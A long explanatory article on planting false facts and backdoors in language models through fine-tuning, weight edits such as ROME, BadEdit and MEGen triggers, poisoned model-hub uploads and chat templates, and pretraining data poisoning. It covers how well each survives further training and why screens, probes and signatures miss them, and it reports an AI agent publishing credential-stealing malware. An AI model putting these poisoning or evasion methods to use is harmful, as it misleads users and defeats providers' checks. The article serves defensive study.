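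GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with the strongest closed models of late 2026. Size alone is unlikely to protect them. Slocum and colleagues tested open-weight model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models adopted the claims at least as readily as the smaller ones.

### A false fact that looks harmless

Providers have reason to screen training data, because a customer could try to train a model to help with crimes. Such screening doesn't always work. For example, Pelrine and colleagues got harmful behaviour out of GPT-4 through its fine-tuning service. False facts are a different problem, since a sentence can be false without containing anything dangerous.

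*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a provider can screen fine-tuning data. The provider can check the text with a safety classifier or another language model acting as a judge, or it can run the data through the model it is about to train and examine that model's internal values.

The false-fact training sets were built around 12 recent events, with the outcome of each event reversed. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any set, and GPT-4o, asked to score the examples for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The same two filters flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice, which is the kind of content they were designed to catch.

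Examining the model's internal values was more informative. The researchers used persona vectors, directions in those values that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The false training sets scored higher than true ones for dishonesty, manipulativeness and hallucination (making things up). But the researchers compared each false set with a true set written in the same way. A provider has no such counterpart for a customer's file, and the file's scores would also reflect its subject and style.

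Even if a provider could reliably detect that a claim contradicts the model's knowledge, it couldn't conclude that the claim is false. Customers often use fine-tuning because the model's knowledge is out of date. In *FineTuneBench*, both the real guideline changes and the invented function names contradicted the models' knowledge. A provider could look up the guidelines, but it couldn't easily check a company's internal product names or prices. If it rejected every claim that contradicted the model's knowledge, it would block many of the updates that customers were paying for.

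A provider might instead look for signs of mass-produced text, such as a frequently repeated name. Apollo Research found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. But honest developers also train on generated text, and a repeated name wouldn't indicate whether the documents were true.

### Checking the model after training

Training a model on false facts can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and someone testing the tuned version might notice. In one experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to arithmetic problems. As the training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model's general ability hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the problem.

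With the 12 recent events, how misaligned the model became depended on whether it had accepted the false outcome. The researchers produced one version of the training data using instructions to assert the outcome without admitting that it was false, then removed those instructions before training. The other version described a coherent world in which the outcome had happened, and it led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. In general, the more strongly the model still represented the true outcome internally, the more misaligned it became.

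Testing for misbehaviour would therefore be most likely to catch false claims that the model had absorbed badly. A false claim that fitted well with the rest of the training data would produce fewer warning signs and might be more convincing to users.

A provider could also use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal values whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They then built a stricter probe using a smaller Llama model in which they had implanted 20 true and 20 false claims. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

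Customers can't run probes on a closed model, but they can question it. Asking the tuned models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, and having a second model question them over several turns also helped. Slocum and colleagues attribute the first result to their documents, which contained words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. The question would probably work less well on claims implanted with text that contained such words less often.

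An honest customer's most useful check is probably to review the examples before uploading them, especially those from outside sources. A hospital knows its own guidelines and can check a contractor's work against them, which the provider usually can't do. Reviewing thousands of examples is slow, though, and a reviewer might miss a false statement that sounds right.

### Who can still tune a closed model

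Fewer customers can now use this route than in 2024. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning (*Deprecations*). Microsoft, which sells access to some of the same models through its Foundry platform, has a different timetable (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026).

| Service | Closed models | Who can train, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models that still support fine-tuning | Organisations with recent use only, until January 6, 2027 |
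| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers who had started by March 31, 2026, until at least the end of September 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and o4-mini | Customers, until Microsoft retires the original model |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Customers of its cloud platform |

OpenAI now refuses fine-tuning access to new and inactive organisations, so an attacker without a suitable account would have to take over an existing customer's account or get false examples into that customer's training data.

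Providers also retire tuned models. OpenAI has scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on October 23, 2026. Microsoft plans to keep tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini running until March 31, 2027, and those of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for a year after training ends. Removing a tuned model also removes any false fact trained into it, but a customer who doesn't know about the false fact may train the replacement on the same file.

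Meanwhile, services for open-weight models are growing. Amazon's Bedrock hosts models that customers have already altered, while Tinker, which Apollo Research used, does the training itself. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker launched in 2025 with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including the company's own Inkling. The largest model has a trillion weights.

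Tinker's customers have much more control over training than OpenAI's ever did. They write the training code and decide what the training should reward, while Tinker supplies the computers. They can also train on plain documents, as Apollo Research did, without turning them into conversations. A company that moves from OpenAI to a service like this gains that control, but the model it trains will usually be one that anyone could download.

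## Edited open-weight models inside commercial products

A company can build a closed commercial service on an open-weight model. It downloads the published weights, adapts them, runs them on rented servers and sells access. Customers see only a chat window or an API. If the downloaded copy contains an edit that plants a false answer, customers get that answer, and the attacker doesn't have to transfer the edit to another model.

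Several parties may handle a model's weights before they reach a commercial product. A developer such as Meta or Alibaba publishes them on a hub, a site that stores models for download, such as Hugging Face. Someone else may fine-tune the model for law or medicine, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and upload the result under a new name. A hosting company then runs one of these versions, and a product company sends its customers' questions to that host. Any of these parties could change the weights, and the next party often knows little about the model beyond its name and description.

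An edited open-weight model inside a commercial product affects users who can't inspect the model and often don't know which one it is. Such edits can't alter ChatGPT or Claude, which don't run on weights from a model hub.

### Products that run on open weights

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, uses a modified open-weight model in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the case, drawing on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The company compared open-weight models on its own tests, chose Qwen, and trained it further on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. The resulting model, Thomson, does about 5 to 10 percent of the work in CoCounsel, mostly reading large collections of contracts when one business is buying another. Models from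 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, do the rest, so a lawyer using CoCounsel could get answers from both open-weight and closed models.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer model on Kimi K2.5 and offers it alongside other companies' models. Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text and is adding the result to its security products. Some companies customise models that aren't open-weight. Reddit, for example, used an Amazon service that supplies checkpoints of Amazon's own Nova models.

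Nobody appears to have published a count of commercial products that run on open weights. The OpenRouter and Vercel figures measure developers' traffic and can't be converted into a number of products. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because it would include CoCounsel, which uses open weights for at most a tenth of its work.

None of these companies is known to have used a maliciously edited model, and they are probably harder targets than most. Hron estimates that Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on its two-year effort, and a company spending that much can afford to check where its starting weights came from. A small firm that needs a chatbot quickly is more likely to choose a version that a stranger has already fine-tuned.

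### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security tried the early steps of this route. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Their imagined victim was a school that wanted a chatbot to teach history.

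The misspelled name was a weak disguise that worked only if someone mistyped or misread it, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's real page. The fake page also warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page did not mention the false fact.

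Huynh and Hardouin wanted to show that a hub could not catch an edited model with benchmarks. They ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, and accuracy differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen covers toxic language, and a history quiz with the right question would have exposed the edit. Their argument still has some force, because a hub can't know which question to ask. They also state that the model's other facts stayed the same, but they report no test of this. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, however, ROME changed many unrelated answers.

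Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done. By then, people had downloaded the model just over 40 times. Huynh told Vice that these people probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was "rather unlikely" that anyone had used the model in production. Hugging Face agreed that the origin of models and data is a key issue and current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour. It also pointed out that Mithril was advertising a product for certifying how a developer trained a model.

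PoisonGPT demonstrated the edit and the upload, but did not show a company building a service on the edited model or a customer receiving the false answer.

### Backdoors that outlast fine-tuning

Anyone who asks PoisonGPT about the moon landing can discover the edit. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input.

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserts backdoors with a weight change similar to ROME's. ROME can use one key for a subject such as "vaccines", but a trigger may appear in any sentence, and the model represents it differently each time. BadEdit therefore computes a separate key and value from each of 15 examples containing the trigger. It also computes updates from clean versions of the examples, so that the model still handles ordinary inputs correctly.

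The attack took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 380 seconds on the larger GPT-J. An older method that retrained the whole model used 67,349 examples and took more than two hours on GPT2-XL. In one test, the trigger, the meaningless string "tq", made the models label any film review containing it as negative. Accuracy on reviews without it hardly changed.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, used a less conspicuous trigger, an ordinary-looking word added to the instruction. They inserted backdoors into a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights in 37 to 243 seconds, using 5 to 30 examples. When triggered, the edited model completed its task but added harmful content. For example, while summarising an article about a former baseball player, it called him a dangerous individual who should be arrested. Without the trigger, it produced the planted content in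 at most 1.4% of cases.

Both groups then retrained their models on the full, clean training sets for the tasks. The table shows how often, in per cent, the trigger worked before and after retraining.

| Attack and model | Film reviews, before → after | News topics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadEdit, GPT2-XL | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| BadEdit, GPT-J | 100 → 89 | 100 → 85 |
| MEGen, Llama 2 7B | 100 → 92–94 | 100 → 95–98 |

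Li and colleagues chose triggers that are very rare in normal text, partly so that later training would not remove them. Clean examples seldom produce the trigger's key, so training on them is unlikely to change the value that the matrix returns for it.

One BadEdit test resembled planting a false fact. When given the trigger and a question about a person's mother tongue, both models output "Hungarian" more than 99% of the time, even after further training on general instructions.

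For spreading a false claim, a backdoor has the drawback that somebody has to supply the trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications, where an applicant who knows the trigger includes it and always gets approval. The bank's other customers would get the usual decisions. MEGen is also limited because its trigger is tied to a particular wording of the instruction, and an attacker who uploads a model doesn't know what instructions a future product will use. Qiu and colleagues report high success across 100 wordings, but they chose a trigger and inserted a backdoor for each one.

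### Whether a false fact survives fine-tuning

An ordinary false fact has no rare trigger to protect it from fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such facts survive fine-tuning on unrelated data, in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table gives the success rate for 100 edits to answers in zsRE, a question-answering dataset, first for MEMIT and then for AlphaEdit.

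| Model | Before fine-tuning | After low-rank adaptation | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99 / 99 | 89 / 85 | 98 / 99 |
| GPT2-XL | 80 / 97 | 58 / 68 | 81 / 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86 / 93 | 76 / 58 | 23 / 22 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally weakens edits substantially and that full fine-tuning removes the most. It lowered the edits' success rate by 38% on average, compared with 29% for low-rank adaptation. But the drop from full fine-tuning was about 5% on GPT-J and 74% on Llama 2, so a company can't assume that its own training will remove an edit.

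In several of the tests, edits were also more likely to last when there were fewer of them. On GPT-J, low-rank adaptation undid 5% of the successful edits after 100 MEMIT edits and 16% after 10,000. For an attacker inserting only a few claims, the loss would be at the low end of that range.

AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit places its changes in little-used directions, which fine-tuning can overwrite with little effect on the answers it is training.

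Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, came closer to an attacker's situation by using ROME to insert one fact at a time. On GPT2-XL, about 80% of the facts from the model's original training survived fine-tuning, and the edited facts survived less often. ROME and MEMIT edits were the most fragile in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME edits lasted best in the fourth, where the fine-tuning text had the same short format as the edits.

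Fine-tuning that removes an edit's false answer doesn't always restore the true one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the original model's answer for where an artist worked was Paris, the edit changed it to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning changed it to London. They also noticed that surviving edits tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano", while edits with rare words tended to disappear. They picked these examples by hand, but if the pattern holds generally, an edit to "microchips" would probably last longer than one to an obscure technical term.

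Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted better when fine-tuning left the edited layer alone. Cheng and colleagues instead found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, as did fine-tuning only the edited layers. They recommend either kind of partial training as a way to remove edits from a model. In their example, 98% of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 still worked after fine-tuning every layer, but only 66% did after fine-tuning the edited layers alone. However, the 98% matches a figure for GPT2-XL in one of the paper's tables. For Llama 2, that table gives between 48% and 66% after fine-tuning every layer, which would remove the advantage of fine-tuning only the edited layers. The recommendation needs another test before anyone relies on it.

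None of these experiments resembles what Thomson Reuters did. Further training on 200 billion tokens might erase far more than a short round of fine-tuning does, particularly if the training text states the true fact many times.

### Compression and merging

Hosts often compress a model before they run it. Quantization does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. The resulting rounding could in principle erase a small edit.

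Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested whether edits survive quantization, using Llama 3 8B and batches of 50 edits. At 4 bits, MEMIT edits scored about 93 out of 100 with the quantization method AWQ and 84 with another, GPTQ. The order of editing and quantization changed these scores by at most 3 points. Below 4 bits, the edits deteriorated quickly. *UniComp* (2026) reports that quantized models kept more than 97% of their scores on ordinary knowledge tests. The measures differ, but they suggest that a good 4-bit version of an edited model will usually still contain the edit.

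Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, was less predictable. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned a quarter of the weights with a method called Wanda, the score for MEMIT edits differed by 24 points depending on whether they edited or pruned first. Editing first generally gave worse scores, so pruning may remove some of an attacker's earlier edits.

People also merge models, averaging the weights of versions that share an ancestor to combine their strengths. Suppose that W is the original matrix, W + Δ is the edited one, and the merged model gives the edited version a share λ. The merged matrix is W + λΔ. For a ROME edit, which changes the output for the subject's key k\* from Wk\* to v\*, the merged output is

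Wk\* + λ(v\* − Wk\*).

Averaging the two models equally therefore moves the output halfway to the false value. Whether this changes the answer depends on how far the output had to move.

In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) merged edited copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the original model to repair the damage editing had done to its general abilities. After merging, the edits' success rate fell from 99.8% to 97.0% on zsRE and from 99.1% to 84.0% on a set of invented facts. These edits came from thoroughly fine-tuning one layer, so a single ROME edit may not survive merging as well.

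Merging can also combine edits from several organisations. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) concerns hospitals and financial firms that want their corrections in a shared model but can't show one another the facts they are editing. A dishonest participant might exploit this secrecy. Even when everyone was honest, merging pushed up to 14% of the combined update outside the directions that AlphaEdit defines as safe, and accuracy on facts close to the edited ones fell by 4.2 points. The paper proposes a different merging rule to prevent these side effects.

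### What attackers have put on model hubs

Recent incidents show that criminals do use hubs, and that some people download models from accounts they have no reason to trust.

In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a weakness in how software refers to models. After a Hugging Face account closes, someone else may be able to register its name. Cloud catalogues and programs that still refer to the old model could then download the new owner's files. The researchers used this to run their own code on cloud machines. They did not change any facts in a model, but an attacker could use the same weakness to distribute an edited model.

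Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that in 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" that posed as an OpenAI project and contained trojan malware. In November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent published a supposed Llama model that was actually a program for stealing login details. Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

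A third case came closer to changing what a model tells its users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes a scan by the security firm malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories. The scan found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small script in the model file that arranges the conversation before the model processes it. In two of the models, the template made every reply begin with a command that would start a hidden trojan. In the other three, it contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

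A template could carry a false fact just as easily. It would work as an in-context edit that comes with the model and affects everyone who uses that copy. The weights would remain exactly as the developer published them, so a company that checked only the weights would miss the edit.

The table compares these cases with PoisonGPT.

| Case | What someone put on the hub | Reported change to facts in the weights |
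|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | A model with a false fact | Yes, with ROME |
| Reused account names, 2025 | Researchers' own code under an old name | None |
| Fake OpenAI project, 2026 | A trojan | None |
| Fake Llama model, 2026 | A program for stealing login details | None, as the files contained no weights |
| Five "uncensored" models, 2026 | Altered templates, two with a trojan | None |

Much of the criminal activity on hubs has little to do with models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes attackers who used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting small applications, to advertise fake computer game cheats.

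Criminals have reason to prefer malware, because stolen passwords can make money right away, whereas a false fact makes money only if somebody benefits from other people believing it. But the absence of reported edits is weak evidence that there are none, because a scanner can recognise a trojan from its code, while no comparable scan of millions of models exists for false facts.

### What hashes and signatures prove

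Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signed files among the defences against tampered weights. Signing usually relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. A developer can publish the hash and sign it with a secret key, so anyone who downloads the model can check that the file is the one the developer signed.

A signature stops an attacker from replacing a model file after the developer has signed it, provided the user checks the signature against the right developer's key. It doesn't show that the model's answers are true. Whoever controlled the "EleuterAI" account could have signed the edited GPT-J, and the valid signature would have proved only that the file came from "EleuterAI".

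Hashes also become less useful each time someone adapts the model. Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all produce a new file with a new hash, so a company that downloads a version of Llama fine-tuned for legal work can't verify it against Meta's original hash. It can only check that it has the file the fine-tuner released, and it has to trust the fine-tuner.

Huynh and Hardouin wanted a stronger guarantee, tying the weights to the data and program that produced them. They argue that publishing the data and code isn't enough because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights. Retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. Their company's proposed tool, AICert, would instead issue a cryptographic certificate during training. The certificate could reveal later edits to the model, but someone would still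 have to read the training data to find a false claim in it.

Hubs could at least ask publishers to disclose their edits. Youssef and colleagues suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare which facts they have edited and how. This would help honest publishers explain their changes, but an attacker would leave out the malicious edit.

### Finding an edit and removing it

A company that still has doubts can examine the model itself. Youssef and colleagues describe classifiers that use the model's hidden states and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. The classifiers work best on edits made with locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and less well on those made with MALMEN, especially when the test questions differ from those used to train the classifier.

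The classifiers also check one fact at a time, so the company first needs a list of questions. That is manageable for a hospital worried about drug doses but not for a general chatbot. Youssef and colleagues would prefer a method that finds edits by analysing the weights alone.

Comparing weights is easy if the suspect file is supposed to be an exact copy. ROME adds the product of one column and one row to a single matrix, so subtracting the original weights leaves zeros everywhere except in that matrix, where every row is a multiple of the same row. Putting the original matrix back removes the edit. In PoisonGPT's case, comparing hashes would have been enough to show that the file had been changed, and replacing it with the real GPT-J would have removed the edit.

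An attacker can make the edit much harder to find and remove by also improving the model through fine-tuning, as in Youssef and colleagues' example of the news summariser. Subtracting the original weights would then show the edit mixed in with all the changes from fine-tuning. Restoring the original weights would remove the edit, but also the improvement that made the company choose the model.

Removing only the edit is harder. By the time of their 2025 position paper, Youssef and colleagues had developed reversal tokens that worked on in-context edits, but nobody had yet applied them to weight edits. They also suggest training models so that any edit made without a private key would ruin the model's general abilities. This remains a proposal, and it would have to allow the fine-tuning that makes open-weight models useful.

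A product company could ask the downloaded version and the developer's original the same questions, focusing on facts that matter to its customers. Most differences would probably be harmless effects of fine-tuning. A person would have to review the rest, but this is much less work than checking every fact the model has learned.

### Which model is answering?

Customers have fewer ways to check a model because they can't examine its file. Asking a chatbot which model it is isn't reliable, since its instructions or fine-tuning can determine the answer. Ellis and colleagues' methods for estimating a closed model's size might reveal that a host had substituted a much smaller model, but they wouldn't detect a ROME edit, which doesn't change the model's size or speed.

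A more sensitive test would send many prompts to both the service and a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to use, then compare the two sets of answers statistically. The customer would need to know which model the service claims to run. Quantization, hidden instructions and different randomness settings can also change the answers, so a difference wouldn't prove that the model had been edited. A close match wouldn't rule out an edit either, because an edit that inserts a single false fact changes few answers unless the prompts ask about that fact.

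A service like CoCounsel is even harder to test from outside, because it uses several models and two questions may go to different ones. Customers who want to know which model answered a question have to ask the service's owner, who can look it up.

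## False claims that enter through a closed model's training data

Providers train closed models partly on web text, so someone can affect a model's weights by publishing a false claim online, even without an account with the provider.

### From a web page to the weights

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, first collects billions of pages. Developers extract the plain text, remove duplicates and pages that look like junk, and train a new model on what remains. This stage is called pretraining, and post-training follows it.

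Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extracted text keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

≈ 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

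The first number comes from about 182,000 crawled pages, of which 3.4% had comments. To avoid tampering with live websites, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies. They then ran these copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set, and the filters removed about 94% of them. Pages with their original comments were removed only slightly less often, so the planted text was not the reason for most of the removals.

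On this estimate, about one attempt in 750 would succeed. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would succeed much more often. But some of the sites may reject or delete a stranger's post, and closed providers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does.

Some planted text is lost before training. Planting text in online advertisements failed because the text that crawlers save doesn't include the advertisements' content. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. This rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

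For an attacker, this route differs from a weight edit in almost every practical respect.

| | Weight edit on a downloaded model | False claim published for training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One chosen answer, though ROME often disturbs others | The attacker chooses the text, but training determines what the model learns from it |
| Delay | Seconds or minutes | Until the provider collects the text, trains a model on it and releases the model |
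| Cost | A computer with a suitable graphics card | Little for writing the text, more for getting it onto many sites |
| Certainty | The attacker can test the edited model before sharing it | The attacker can't test the result until the new model comes out |
| Reach | People who use that copy | Potentially everyone who uses the closed model |

### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples even when a model trains on more text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

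The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random points. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

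The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

A second backdoor made an open-weight model switch from English to German. Again, its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the kind of post-training commercial models get.

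The main experiment taught these models to produce meaningless text in response to a phrase that ordinary users would never type, and none of them learned a false belief. Teaching that response is probably much easier than changing a fact, because no other training document teaches a different response to the phrase. A claim that vaccines contain microchips has to compete with all the accurate text about vaccines in the training set, and a larger training set contains more of it. The number of documents an attacker needs might therefore stay small for an obscure subject but grow with the training set for a well-known one. Souly and colleagues leave open how this number varies with the behaviour being taught.

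### False facts in the training text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular open training set. Researchers at New York University replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. They still did as well as clean models on standard tests, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

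That share is about six times the one that worked in Souly and colleagues' largest model. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would be 100 million tokens, or roughly 60,000 documents of the length they used. An attacker would have to place that much text if planting false facts depends on the share of the training data, but far less might be enough if it depends on the absolute number of documents, as it did for gibberish. The medical experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

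It also measured a general tendency to make medical errors, whereas an edit targets a specific claim. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes the corresponding attack on the weights. The researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert particular false statements and tested this on 1,025 of them. They report that the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

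Graf and colleagues came closer to testing the planting of a chosen claim. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then tested which company each model favoured in 20 new comparisons by swapping the names in a sentence and checking which version had the higher probability under the model.

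The comments clearly shifted the models' preferences. After post-training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring about commercial models, which are much larger and go through far more post-training. But the trend may not hold at that scale, and a preference between two companies is closer to an opinion than a fact.

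Graf and colleagues also used their survival rate and the figure of 250 documents to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. That is probably too low. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text. In Graf and colleagues' own largest model, even the lowest share amounts to about 10,000 comments.

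A provider is unlikely to notice a small amount of false text from a drop in the model's quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and its stage of training. As ε approaches zero, so does the damage. They used larger shares than studies of targeted attacks do, so extending the curve down to a few hundred documents is a guess, but it fits the medical models' normal test scores.

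Correcting a false claim may also take more than training the model on the right answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. Later training on the truth restored the correct fact but not the decisions that depended on it. They also used real Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people had been arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped giving the exaggerated number but still stated that people had been arrested for arson, so a provider that tested only for the number would have concluded that the problem was gone.

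Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey lists defences against attackers who can influence training data, including recording where each text came from, removing duplicates, scanning for poisoned text and running private tests. Scans should work better on gibberish than on false facts, because a false sentence about medicine looks much like a true one.

### Propaganda sites and chatbots

The best-known suspected attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network has about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the copy in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that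 the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming".

Audits differ on how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers. In April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, although Gemini's rate was 13.5%.

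Much of the gap probably comes from the questions and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that labelled the claim as disinformation. Their own sample is small, at 13 questions. Neither percentage shows how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because both audits chose questions about known false claims.

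In November 2025, an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) described an even more informal check that reused two of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues think that the false answers mostly came from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, all to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. Only four used the links to support a false claim. The researchers take this as evidence against grooming.

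But a deliberate campaign can exploit a data void, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to do so. A propagandist might, for example, publish the only articles on an invented laboratory. However, the audit suggests that this works poorly on subjects that reputable news organisations have covered.

Alyukov and colleagues' audit is weak evidence about what closed models learned in training, mainly because the chatbots it tested could search the web. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the system found the page when the user asked, so it isn't evidence that the model learned the claim in training. The absence of links isn't evidence against learning either, because a model can repeat claims from its training data without citing anything.

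An auditor could separate claims a model learned in training from claims it found through search by asking the same questions with search turned off. The auditor could also check when a claim first appeared, since one that appeared after the model's training data ended can't have come from pretraining. Without these checks, the audits can't show that the Pravda network has changed any model's weights.

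A provider can block a site from search results immediately, but removing a claim the model has learned requires more training. A known network is fairly easy to filter out before training. A provider can exclude 150 domains by name, and removing duplicates would catch many republished articles. Comments scattered across thousands of respectable sites would be harder to exclude.

### Text written by other models

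Developers also train models on text from other models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student can train on text the teacher generated or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text.

An edited open-weight model could affect a closed model through its training data. The edited model might write that vaccines contain microchips, someone might post the answer online, and the closed model's provider might later train on it. The false claim would then have the same effect as one written by a person.

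In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
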